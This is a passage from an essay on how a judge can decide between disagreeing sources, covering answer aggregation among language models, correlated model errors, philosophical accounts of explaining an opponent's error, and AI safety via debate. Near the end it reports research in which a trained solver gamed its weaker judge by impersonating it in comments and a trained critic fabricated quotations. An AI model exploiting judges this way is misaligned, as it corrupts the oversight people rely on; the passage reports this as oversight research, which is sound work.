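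Averaging over whole domains gave better results. With Mistral-7B as the predictor and Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as sources, larger models tended to score higher. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.50. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Each data point is one model in one domain, so differences in difficulty between domains could explain part of the correlation. But the gap between two models' scores in a domain also tended to match the gap in their accuracy, so a judge could use the average scores to compare two models on a scientific subject. The scores would help much less with a single disputed answer, and in general knowledge they could lead the judge to pick the worse model.

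### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, do without a predictor and use only how often models agree. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, make independent errors, and are right with probabilities x and y. They agree with probability

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

This can't tell the judge which model is better, because x and y are interchangeable. With three models, there are three agreement rates and three unknowns. Take Alice, Bob and Dan, who are right 80, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. Alice agrees with each of the others on 56 per cent of questions, and Bob and Dan agree with each other on 52 per cent. Writing a, b and d for each person's value of 2x − 1, the judge can double each agreement rate and subtract 1 to get ab = 0.12, ad = 0.12 and bd = 0.04. Then

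a² = (ab × ad) / bd = 0.0144 / 0.04 = 0.36

so a is 0.6 and Alice is right 80 per cent of the time. The judge has found this out without knowing any answers, provided that all three do better than guessing.

One of Ai and colleagues' methods similarly looks for the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement, then gives each model's vote the weight

ln[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

where K is the number of options. They prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate if the errors are independent and the accuracies are known. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, so the better model outweighs five of the others.

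They also show that the surprisingly popular method can do worse than majority voting. Suppose two of four models are always right and the other two guess. The answer to a question is yes, but both guessers say no, so voting gives a tie. The surprisingly popular method penalises the reliable models for agreeing, because each one's yes makes the other's fully expected. The expected number of yes votes is 2⅓, more than the actual two, so the method picks no.

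Ai and colleagues propose an *inverse* rule, which calculates how many yes votes to expect if every model had given the opposite answer. Here the expected number is 1⅔, and the actual number is two, which is higher, so the rule picks yes. Across all the ways the guessers might answer, the inverse rule is always right, voting is right seven times in eight, and the surprisingly popular method is right three times in four.

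Ai and colleagues argue that the surprisingly popular method corrects for systematic mistakes in human crowds, but that capable models make fewer such mistakes, so the correction does more harm than good. But the method works with people because some of them know about the trap in a particular question, and Ai and colleagues' version leaves this out. Instead of asking models for predictions, they calculate expectations from agreement over the whole set of questions, after shuffling the options, so the expectations can't reflect a trap in any one question. The older method, which asks for predictions, might do better with models that can describe such traps.

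The gains on real questions were small. Ai and colleagues combined answers from GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Majority voting was right on 89.3 per cent of questions, the inverse rule on 90.0 and the weighted vote on 90.4. The best single model got 91.0, but picking it out would have required an answer key. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, majority voting was right 17 per cent of the time and the weighted vote 25 per cent.

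### Models that share mistakes

Shared mistakes can reverse the judge's conclusion about who is more accurate. Suppose Bob and Dan are still right 60 per cent of the time but learned from the same textbook, so they agree on 80 per cent of questions instead of 52. The calculation above would then put their accuracy at 89 per cent each and Alice's at 58.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure corrects for this:

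(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with ten options would agree on about 81 per cent of the questions by chance. If they agree on 90 per cent, they score 0.47. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more similar errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or underlying design.

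Some of the similarity between models' answers has nothing to do with knowledge. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed much more often than expected by chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. A source could therefore predict another's answer correctly just because both have the same habits.

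A language model acting as judge may also share these habits. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B did better than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51 against 41 per cent). All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

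This weakens any test that relies on differences between sources. If two models make the same mistake, they agree, so no dispute alerts the judge. If they disagree but both expect agreement, the two-way test is inconclusive.

Some pairs of models are more alike than others, however. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on a set of hard science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer 47 per cent of the time in the most similar pair and 2 per cent in the least similar. A judge who can choose the sources should look for a dissimilar pair.

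The type of question also matters. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose between 12 answers from one strong model. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this method did as well as choosing with an answer key. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so many different wrong answers are possible. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that a model's most common wrong answer made up 20 to 63 per cent of its wrong answers on AIME problems, compared with 65 to 87 per cent on an easier set.

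### Asking models about other models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked models directly for meta-predictions. Five models answered yes-or-no and true-or-false questions and estimated what percentage of language models would give each answer. Their estimates closely followed the actual votes, but their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right.

The surprisingly popular method still brought no consistent improvement when it used real predictions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues applied it to repeated answers from a single model on 100 factual questions, and it scored within about two percentage points of majority voting for each of the five models. They argue that the method needs a minority that knows the truth and expects the majority to be wrong, and that groups of language models rarely contain such a minority.

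The results on a harder exam are difficult to interpret. According to the main text, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer would have been right 80 per cent of the time, but according to an appendix, the method itself brought large gains. There were only 35 questions, and the exam's makers had screened out questions that leading models could answer. On yes-or-no questions chosen in this way, reversing the models' answer will often be right because of the selection alone.

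Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had three models predict whether six others would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. The predictions were right 79 per cent of the time, or 82 per cent when the models bet imaginary coins on them. Four of the six models answered at least 90 per cent of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22 and 38 per cent correctly. Someone who knew these rates in advance could have been right 86 per cent of the time by always predicting each model's usual result. The predicting models had to learn the rates as they went along, and with bets they reached 87 per cent by the last quarter of the questions. They may have learned which models were weak without being able to predict which questions a given model would get wrong.

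A weak model's uncertainty can sometimes predict when a stronger model will fail. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) studies when a small model should pass a question to a large one. It measures the small model's uncertainty by how much its repeated answers differ in meaning. Given one question that the large model got wrong and one that it got right, the small model was more uncertain about the first roughly 72 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The researchers had assumed that this uncertainty could reveal nothing about the large model. The test used only 96 questions, but the result is plausible because some questions are hard for everyone. Bob may therefore be able to predict when Alice is likely to be wrong, but not what she will say.

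The two-way test also depends on how well a model can predict a model other than itself. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict details of their own behaviour, such as the second character of a reply or whether a number they gave would be even, and then trained other models to predict the same details. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was more capable and had seen as many examples of Llama's behaviour. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily learn all of a weaker model's habits. Binder and colleagues found no such advantage for self-prediction on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

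The advantage also seems to disappear when models predict whether an answer is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent benefit from having a model predict its own correctness instead of another model's, across five families with 3 to 72 billion parameters. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tests whether models can predict which considerations will most affect a forecast, and finds them at most marginally more accurate about their own forecasts than about another model's. These results may differ from Binder and colleagues' because the second character of a reply depends on quirks of one model, while other models can also recognize a difficult question. If so, Alice isn't at much of a disadvantage in judging where Bob will go wrong, but she may still struggle to predict his exact answer.

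### The missing trial

There seems to be no published trial of the two-way test between a stronger and a weaker language model. Todasco tested predictions in only one direction, and they were about whether an answer is right, not what the answer is. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked about language models in general, not about one particular model. Other peer-prediction schemes for models, such as the one in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025), score the models' answers without having the models predict each other.

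A trial would not be hard to run. Two models of different strength would answer questions with known answers, and each would predict the other's exact answer before seeing it. Researchers would then measure how often the test picked one model when the two disagreed, and how often it picked the one that was right. They would also need to compare the test with always trusting the stronger model. If the test did no better, it might still identify the stronger model, but it would not help on questions where the weaker one is right.

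## Explaining an opponent's error as evidence of being right

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VII.14), Aristotle advises explaining the cause of an error as well as stating the truth, because people believe the true view more readily when they understand why the false one appears true. He then explains that bodily pleasures seem more worth having than they are because they drive out pain and feel stronger by contrast with it.

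Alice could do the same for Bob's answer to the rolling circle puzzle. Suppose the judge leans towards 3 because most people say it. Alice points out that anyone who divides the large circumference by the small one gets 3, however many times the circle actually turns. If she is right, about as many people would say 3 whether the answer was 3 or 4, so the judge should stop treating their agreement as evidence. Their agreement fails Goldman's condition for relying on the number of experts who agree, which is that they must be more likely to agree on a claim when it is true than when it is false.

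This removes a reason to believe Bob but gives the judge no reason to believe 4. Obvious methods often give right answers, so Alice still has to show that this one fails here.

### Galileo and the cannonball

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre based an account of scientific progress on explanations of this kind in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977). He begins with an everyday example of a man who believes that his colleagues value him highly and is then suddenly fired. Everything the man took as a sign of respect could now mean something else. To make sense of what happened, he needs a new account that also explains why he believed the old one and how it misled him.

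MacIntyre thinks sciences get through crises in the same way. With a better theory, scientists can see why they had to give up or change the previous one, and why it was credible until then. People who hold the old theory can't give a similar account of the new one.

His example is Galileo, which the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in more detail in *Explanation and Practical Reason*. Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it. This fits a cart, which stops when the horse stops pulling. But a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and philosophers at Padua and elsewhere searched in vain for whatever was still pushing it. In theories based on inertia, steady motion needs no cause, which explains why their search failed.

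Someone who accepts inertia can explain both where Aristotle's theory worked and where it failed. Friction stops carts and affects nearly everything else people push or pull, so it was natural to conclude that motion needs a mover. A follower of Aristotle had no comparable explanation of why Galileo's approach worked so well. Taylor contrasts this with a football match, where each team's goals are counted separately and then compared. The two theories of motion also differ in how well their supporters can explain the other side.

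According to Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, MacIntyre later listed three requirements for resolving such a crisis. People must solve the problem that caused it, explain why their old view was open to that failure, and show how both fit into the larger history of their tradition. A critic who explains well why economists fail to foresee recessions but can't foresee one himself has not met the first requirement.

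Lutz also stresses MacIntyre's view that people judge rival traditions by standards they learned from their own. This makes it hard to show that the losing side has no good explanation of the winning side, because each side will judge explanations by its own standards.

### Moves that correct a mistake

Taylor tries to show how an argument can be settled rationally even if the two sides start without an agreed test. The cannonball is the easiest case, since the Aristotelians already knew they had a problem.

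The wider change in science is harder to justify. Earlier thinkers wanted to know the place of each thing in a meaningful order, and thought control over nature was unimportant and could never amount to much. They could therefore dismiss the new science's aims, but they couldn't explain its spectacular success at controlling nature. Taylor admits that this argument depends on results. If the two sides had debated before either had any, he says, the result would have been a stand-off. Someone judging between two sources on a new question often has no results to go on either.

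Taylor's last kind of argument doesn't depend on results. Someone walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant. He looks again carefully and sees a pink elephant with yellow spots. He trusts the second look more because he knows that looking carefully reduces mistakes, even though what he now believes is less likely than "maybe an elephant, maybe not". Similarly, Joe doubts that he loves Anne because he resents her, until he realises that people can feel both. He infers that his new view is better from being able to identify the confusion he got rid of, whereas we usually call a change of mind an improvement because the new view is better.

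Alice could try to change Bob's mind by agreeing that dividing the circumferences gives the number of turns along a straight line, then asking whether bending the line into a circle turns the small circle any further. If Bob sees that it does, he has noticed something he had overlooked. He can't do the same for Alice, because she has already considered the circumferences.

The judge can watch whether either source changes the other's mind, and at what point. But people also give in to pressure, and converts to a false theory often feel that they have escaped a confusion. Even a real improvement shows only that the new view is better than the old one, and Taylor says a third view may be better still.

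### Answering every objection

A judge who can't follow the explanations may still learn something from how the argument goes. Goldman says a listener has *direct argumentative justification* when he has good reason to accept an expert's premises and to think that they support her conclusion. In *indirect argumentative justification*, the listener can't assess the argument, but infers from the way the expert argues that she has more expertise and is therefore probably right.

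In Goldman's example, one expert offers a rebuttal whenever her opponent presents evidence, while he never manages to rebut hers. The listener doesn't know whether any of the rebuttals are sound. But if she knew more than her opponent, that would explain the pattern, so the listener has some reason to trust her.

The inference has two steps, and both are uncertain. Suppose the speaker who answers every objection is the better informed one 70 per cent of the time, and the better informed one is right in 73 per cent of disagreements, as the original Alice was. If arguing well has no other connection with being right, the chance that this speaker is right is

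0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27 ≈ 59 per cent

Goldman also considers quick and smooth replies, which might show that a speaker has thought about the objections before. He calls such signs far more tenuous, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can learn to reply this way without having the knowledge. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it, as they did in the days of the sophists and still do in adversarial courts. Language models can also reply fluently to any objection in seconds, whether or not they have a good answer.

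Ignoring style and noting only which objections get an answer doesn't solve the problem. Anyone can reply to any objection, and a listener who can't assess rebuttals may not recognise an empty one. One side can also raise objections faster than the other can answer them. For example, showing that records aren't forged might take an afternoon, while claiming that they are takes a few seconds.

Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as who wrote Shakespeare's plays, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. A person can know the answers to the secondary questions thoroughly and still be largely wrong about the primary ones. Goldman allows that such a person is an expert, but only in a weak sense. People show this secondary knowledge when they answer objections and when they predict an opponent's answer, so doing both well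 is weaker evidence than it seems that they are right about the primary questions.

The listener is another source of error. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non Experts*, object that work in Goldman's tradition assumes competent and unbiased novices. They draw on Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people evaluate what they are told, which found that people more readily accept claims that fit their existing views. A listener may therefore think the speaker he already agreed with answered everything and the other dodged.

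Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo also describe a more hopeful argument by Elizabeth Anderson. She thinks laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can discover that people who deny climate change avoid peer review and don't argue rationally. In a dispute between two sources, the judge could similarly check whether one of them keeps repeating a claim without responding to the other's rebuttal. This is easier than deciding whether the rebuttal is good. It will catch careless sources but miss clever ones, because they will always give some response.

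### Both sides have an explanation

MacIntyre's test works well for Galileo because only one side could explain the other. In most disputes, though, each side has an explanation of why the other is wrong. The Shakespeare scholar says the amateur is a snob who can't believe that a glover's son wrote *Hamlet*. The amateur says the scholar would lose her reputation if she admitted that the Earl of Oxford wrote it. Psychologists call the attitude behind such explanations *naive realism*, the tendency to assume that one sees the world as it really is. As Steglich-Petersen and Skipper describe it in *Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight*, people who disagree will each tend to think the other's judgement is biased or otherwise flawed.

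Either explanation might be true without telling the judge much. The scholar may really fear for her reputation and also be right about the plays. What matters is how much easier it is to find such an explanation for someone who is wrong than for someone who is right. Suppose the amateur could find one for 95 per cent of opponents who are wrong and 90 per cent of those who are right. If the judge was undecided, the chance that the scholar is wrong rises only to

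0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 per cent

and her explanation of the amateur will probably cancel out even that.

### The illusion of asymmetric insight

The judge might ask each source which of them understands the other better. *You Don't Know Me, But I Know You* (Pronin, Kruger and colleagues, 2001) found in six studies that people tend to believe they know others better than others know them. This can't be true of most people, because if Alice understands Bob better than he understands her, he can't also understand her better than she understands him.

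Steglich-Petersen and Skipper describe five of the studies. In the first, people rated from 1 to 11 how well they knew a close friend and how well the friend knew them, and tended to rate their own knowledge higher. College roommates did the same. Strangers who had just had a short conversation thought they had learned more about their partner than their partner had learned about them.

In another study, people who completed word fragments such as "g _ _ l" thought that other participants' word choices were more revealing than their own. Pronin and colleagues' sixth study extended the result to groups. Members believed that their own group understood rival groups better than those groups understood it.

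The roommates' bias was stronger for negative qualities and for private ones, such as real feelings, motives, and doing things just to fit in. Explanations of an opponent's error often appeal to such qualities. When the amateur says that the scholar is protecting her reputation, he is claiming to know an unflattering motive that he can't observe. The judge should therefore be particularly wary of such explanations, even when they are sincere.

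Psychologists disagree about the cause of the illusion. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people think they are harder to know than others because they see their own private thoughts as essential to who they are, but judge others by their behaviour. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper think the causation may run the other way, and that people conclude they are hard to know because they feel misunderstood. On their account, people read ambiguous evidence about others as confirming what they already believed, and so become too confident in their insight. If that is right, a source who hears more from an opponent could become more confident of understanding him without understanding him any better.

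The ratings measure people's beliefs about their own insight, not their actual insight. One friend in a pair may well understand the other better, and the two-way prediction test could help show which one does.

### Making an explanation testable

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, in *Science as Successful Prediction*, distinguishes progressive from degenerating changes to a theory. A change is progressive if the new version predicts something new and at least some of its predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if scientists only adjust the theory to fit what they already know. The judge can apply the same standard to explanations of error. If friction stops the cart, it should roll further on a smoother road, and people can check this without understanding the physics.

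Suppose Alice and Bob have heard each other's answers to the circle puzzle. Alice says that Bob divided the circumferences and forgot that the path is curved. Bob says that Alice counted the starting position as an extra turn. Both explanations fit, since the first leads to Bob's answer of 3 and the second to Alice's answer of 4.

The judge now asks about two new cases. In one, the small circle rolls along a straight line as long as the large circumference. In the other, a coin rolls around a second coin of the same size. Alice and Bob each write down what they expect the other to say before they see any new answers:

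| | Straight line | Two equal coins |
|---|---|---|
| Alice predicts that Bob says | 3 | 1 |
| Bob says | 3 | 1 |
| Bob predicts that Alice says | 4 | 2 |
| Alice says | 3 | 2 |
| The judge counts | 3 | 2 |

Bob's explanation fails on the straight line, where someone who counts the starting position as a turn would say 4. Alice's explanation is right both times, and it correctly identifies where Bob's method works. The judge can fill in the last row for the coins by holding one still and rolling the other around it. If the head on the moving coin starts upright, it will be upright again halfway round, after one full turn.

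The predictions show that Alice understands Bob's method better than he understands hers. The judge had to roll the coins to learn that she is also right about the curve. A source can explain an opponent's mistake correctly and still give a worse answer, like the earlier source who always added a turn, even when the small circle rolled around the inside of the large one.

Many subjects have no equivalent of the two coins, but a source can sometimes invent one. Suppose the amateur's main evidence is that events in the plays resemble events in the Earl of Oxford's life. The scholar replies that anybody can find such resemblances in any large set of plays. She could predict that if the amateur is given another author's plays without being told who wrote them, he will find just as many. If he finds as many, the judge learns that the resemblances are poor evidence for Oxford, without having to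 know anything about Elizabethan theatre.

Accusations of bias can be testable too. If Bob says that Alice recommends a drug because its maker pays her, he should expect researchers without such funding to recommend it less often. The study of cancer drugs that Goldman cites found such a difference. That finding would support Bob's claim that money influences researchers, though Alice might still be right about this drug.

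### Before and after the answer

Once Bob has answered, Alice can explain almost anything he says. If he says 3, she can say that he divided the circumferences. If he says 9, he compared the areas, and if he says 6, he divided the large circle's diameter by the small one's radius. If he says 2, he knew that the curve mattered but subtracted a turn instead of adding one. She will seem perceptive every time. But if she has to predict his answer, she must choose one of these mistakes and may choose the wrong one.

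Explaining a mistake after hearing it is therefore much easier than predicting it. Among the science teachers in the earlier study, those who knew the right answer named their pupils' most common mistake only about half the time. Many of those who missed it could probably have explained it as soon as they heard it. A judge who accepts such explanations will have evidence in more cases, but sources who are wrong can give them too. He can let Alice hear Bob's first answer, as in the coin example, and judge her explanation by how well she predicts his next ones.

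A bare prediction has the opposite weakness, because someone who has memorised that people say 3 can predict Bob's answer as well as Alice can without knowing what is wrong with it. When Alice explains the error, she claims that the curve adds a turn, and the judge can check that claim separately. Her explanation also helps the judge when her prediction fails for an unimportant reason. Suppose a circle of radius 2 rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 7, and Alice expects Bob to say 3½, but he divides 7 by 2 carelessly and gets 3. Her prediction alone would suggest that she didn't understand his mistake. If she also wrote down the method she expected him to use, the judge can ask Bob to show his working and see that he used it.

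## Debates before a weak judge

If Alice explains Bob's mistake and the judge can check her explanation, he may not have to work out which of them knows more. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models to argue in this way. Two models hear a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model made the most true and useful points, and one model's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues hope this will make models honest because, they claim, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

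In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess only one fact about passports, instead of comparing everything about the two places. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska wasn't the best choice.

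### Finding the false step

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. The judge can add and can test a single number, but he doesn't have time to test them all. He asks Alice how many primes there are in each half of the range. The true counts are 15 and 10, so she has to hide the extra prime in one of the halves. If she says 15 and 11, Bob challenges the upper half, she splits it again, and so on:

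| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 51–75 | 7 | 6 |
| 51–62 | 4 | 3 |
| 51–56 | 2 | 1 |
| 51–53 | 2 | 1 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 |

Alice ends up claiming that 51 is prime, and the judge refutes her by dividing it by 3. Narrowing the dispute to a single number takes seven steps for the numbers up to 100 and only about 40 for the numbers up to a trillion. If Alice had given the correct count, 25, Bob would have had no false count to challenge.

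Bob has to direct the judge to the half that contains Alice's mistake, so he needs to know where it is. But he hears her numbers before he challenges them, and he can find the false one by counting the primes himself. He doesn't need to know why she went wrong, or to predict her wrong total, as the two-way prediction test would require.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe which questions a judge could settle with the help of debate. Let H be a judge who can check arguments in polynomial time, meaning that the time he needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one model offers him an argument x about a question q, he can settle questions of the form "Is there an x that makes H(q, x) true?", a class called NP. If a second model can reply with y, he can settle "Is there an x such that H(q, x, y) is true for every y?" Each further reply adds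 another "there is" or "for every" to the questions he can settle. If the debate's length may grow polynomially, he can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because it assumes that both debaters always find the best move. If Bob can't count the primes, he can't tell which half is false, and Alice may get away with answering 26. In the original proposal, the honest side might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a dishonest opponent who can use exponentially many.

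### Debates about a hidden text

In 2018 language models could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only a few pixels of each image. The debaters chose those pixels, and could pick misleading ones but couldn't fake them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

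In early experiments from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of written debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge and got good results with human debaters, but not when GPT-4 debated.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, succeeded with language models. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. Two models, each defending an assigned answer, argued for three rounds and could quote from the story, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. For comparison, Khan and colleagues used consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The consultant's answer was wrong half the time. These are the judges' success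 rates:

| | Language models as judges | People as judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Consultancy is easy to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that it may encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If a judge believes every consultant, the judge's accuracy will be exactly 50%.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. In a debate, the side with the right answer gained more from this, probably because the story contained better passages for that side to quote.

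Quotations seem to explain most of the success. An AI judge did much better with only the quotations than with both quotations and arguments, and it did worst with arguments alone. When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater with the right one had made a weak case, usually by quoting the wrong passages. The debaters therefore helped mainly by finding evidence, which doesn't require much insight into an opponent's mistakes. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, because without it a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right.

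Verified evidence can mislead a judge who can check only a few facts. Suppose the judge in the Shakespeare dispute has time to look up one fact, and chooses the amateur's statement that the Earl of Oxford travelled in Italy. He finds that it is true and trusts the amateur more, although the scholar never denied it and it is weak evidence of who wrote the plays. He might have judged better by checking nothing and thinking about the arguments.

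### When the judge can see everything

A judge who has the same information as the debaters needs their reasoning more than their quotations. A 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton tested such debates on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a second copy of the same model acted as critic. The critic could agree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this with a version of consultancy in which the first copy defended its solution and there was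 no critic.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. They also read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, to see how often it had done its own checking:

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
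| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism. Five pairs are too few to tell which of these conditions matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models.

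In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two of the debates. One was about a program that was given a number of nodes, n, and a target, s, and had to build a tree, a branching diagram with a single node at the top. Each node is assigned a count of itself and every node below it, and the counts have to add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other node hangs directly from the top one, but the program rejected only targets below n. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with three nodes the total is at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would accept a target of 3. The judge checked this and rejected the program.

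In the other debate, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge dismissed the objection without looking at the code, wrongly claiming that it had a special case for zero.

Here, unlike in the debates about hidden stories, the judges who improved did so because the critic understood the other side's error. But the critic had seen the solution and was a copy of the model that wrote it, so finding the error didn't require knowing more than the opponent. A two-way test between two copies of one model might find no difference in knowledge. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later exchanges, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

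A critic may also be right that a solution is wrong but mistaken about why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this without debates, using long solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On graduate-level science questions, the best model named the first error in 69 per cent of the flawed solutions. Having a correct solution to compare probably helps, but even when the researchers gave the model o3 one and told it which solution was flawed, it found the first error only 79 per cent of the time.

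The models did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for a bad reason. The best model found the flaw in 40 per cent of these arguments, and human experts found it in 26 per cent. A judge who checks only whether the critic's verdict is right would accept all of these arguments.

### Training models to win

The language models in these experiments had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. When the model presented its solutions unopposed, it learned to exploit the judge, for instance by claiming that problems were flawed and by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

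In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic, compared with 72.6 without it and 77.3 for a model trained with an answer key. The peak was only slightly higher with the critic than without it, but accuracy with the critic then stayed close to its peak. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

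The critic didn't become honest, though. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this. Kenton and colleagues had instructed the critic to admit when a solution was correct, but by late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward. Some of its objections identified real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording. With an even weaker judge, it fabricated quotations from the solver, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this judge more accurate, which was unexpected given Elasky and colleagues' result about later exchanges. The critics in that study had no training in deception, so replies may have had less to correct.

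In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. A source can therefore recognize its opponent's mistake and still lose the debate because it fails to persuade the judge.

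### Changing people's minds

Human judges usually have opinions before a debate begins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They arranged for about half of their 507 participants to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific question, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for these aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

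People who read a debate went from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct, while those who talked to a single consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but some of it may have happened anyway, because people who start below 50 per cent on a question with two options tend to improve if they guess again. The final score is also far below the 88 per cent in Khan and colleagues' study, where the judges could rely on verified quotations.

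Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped people and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

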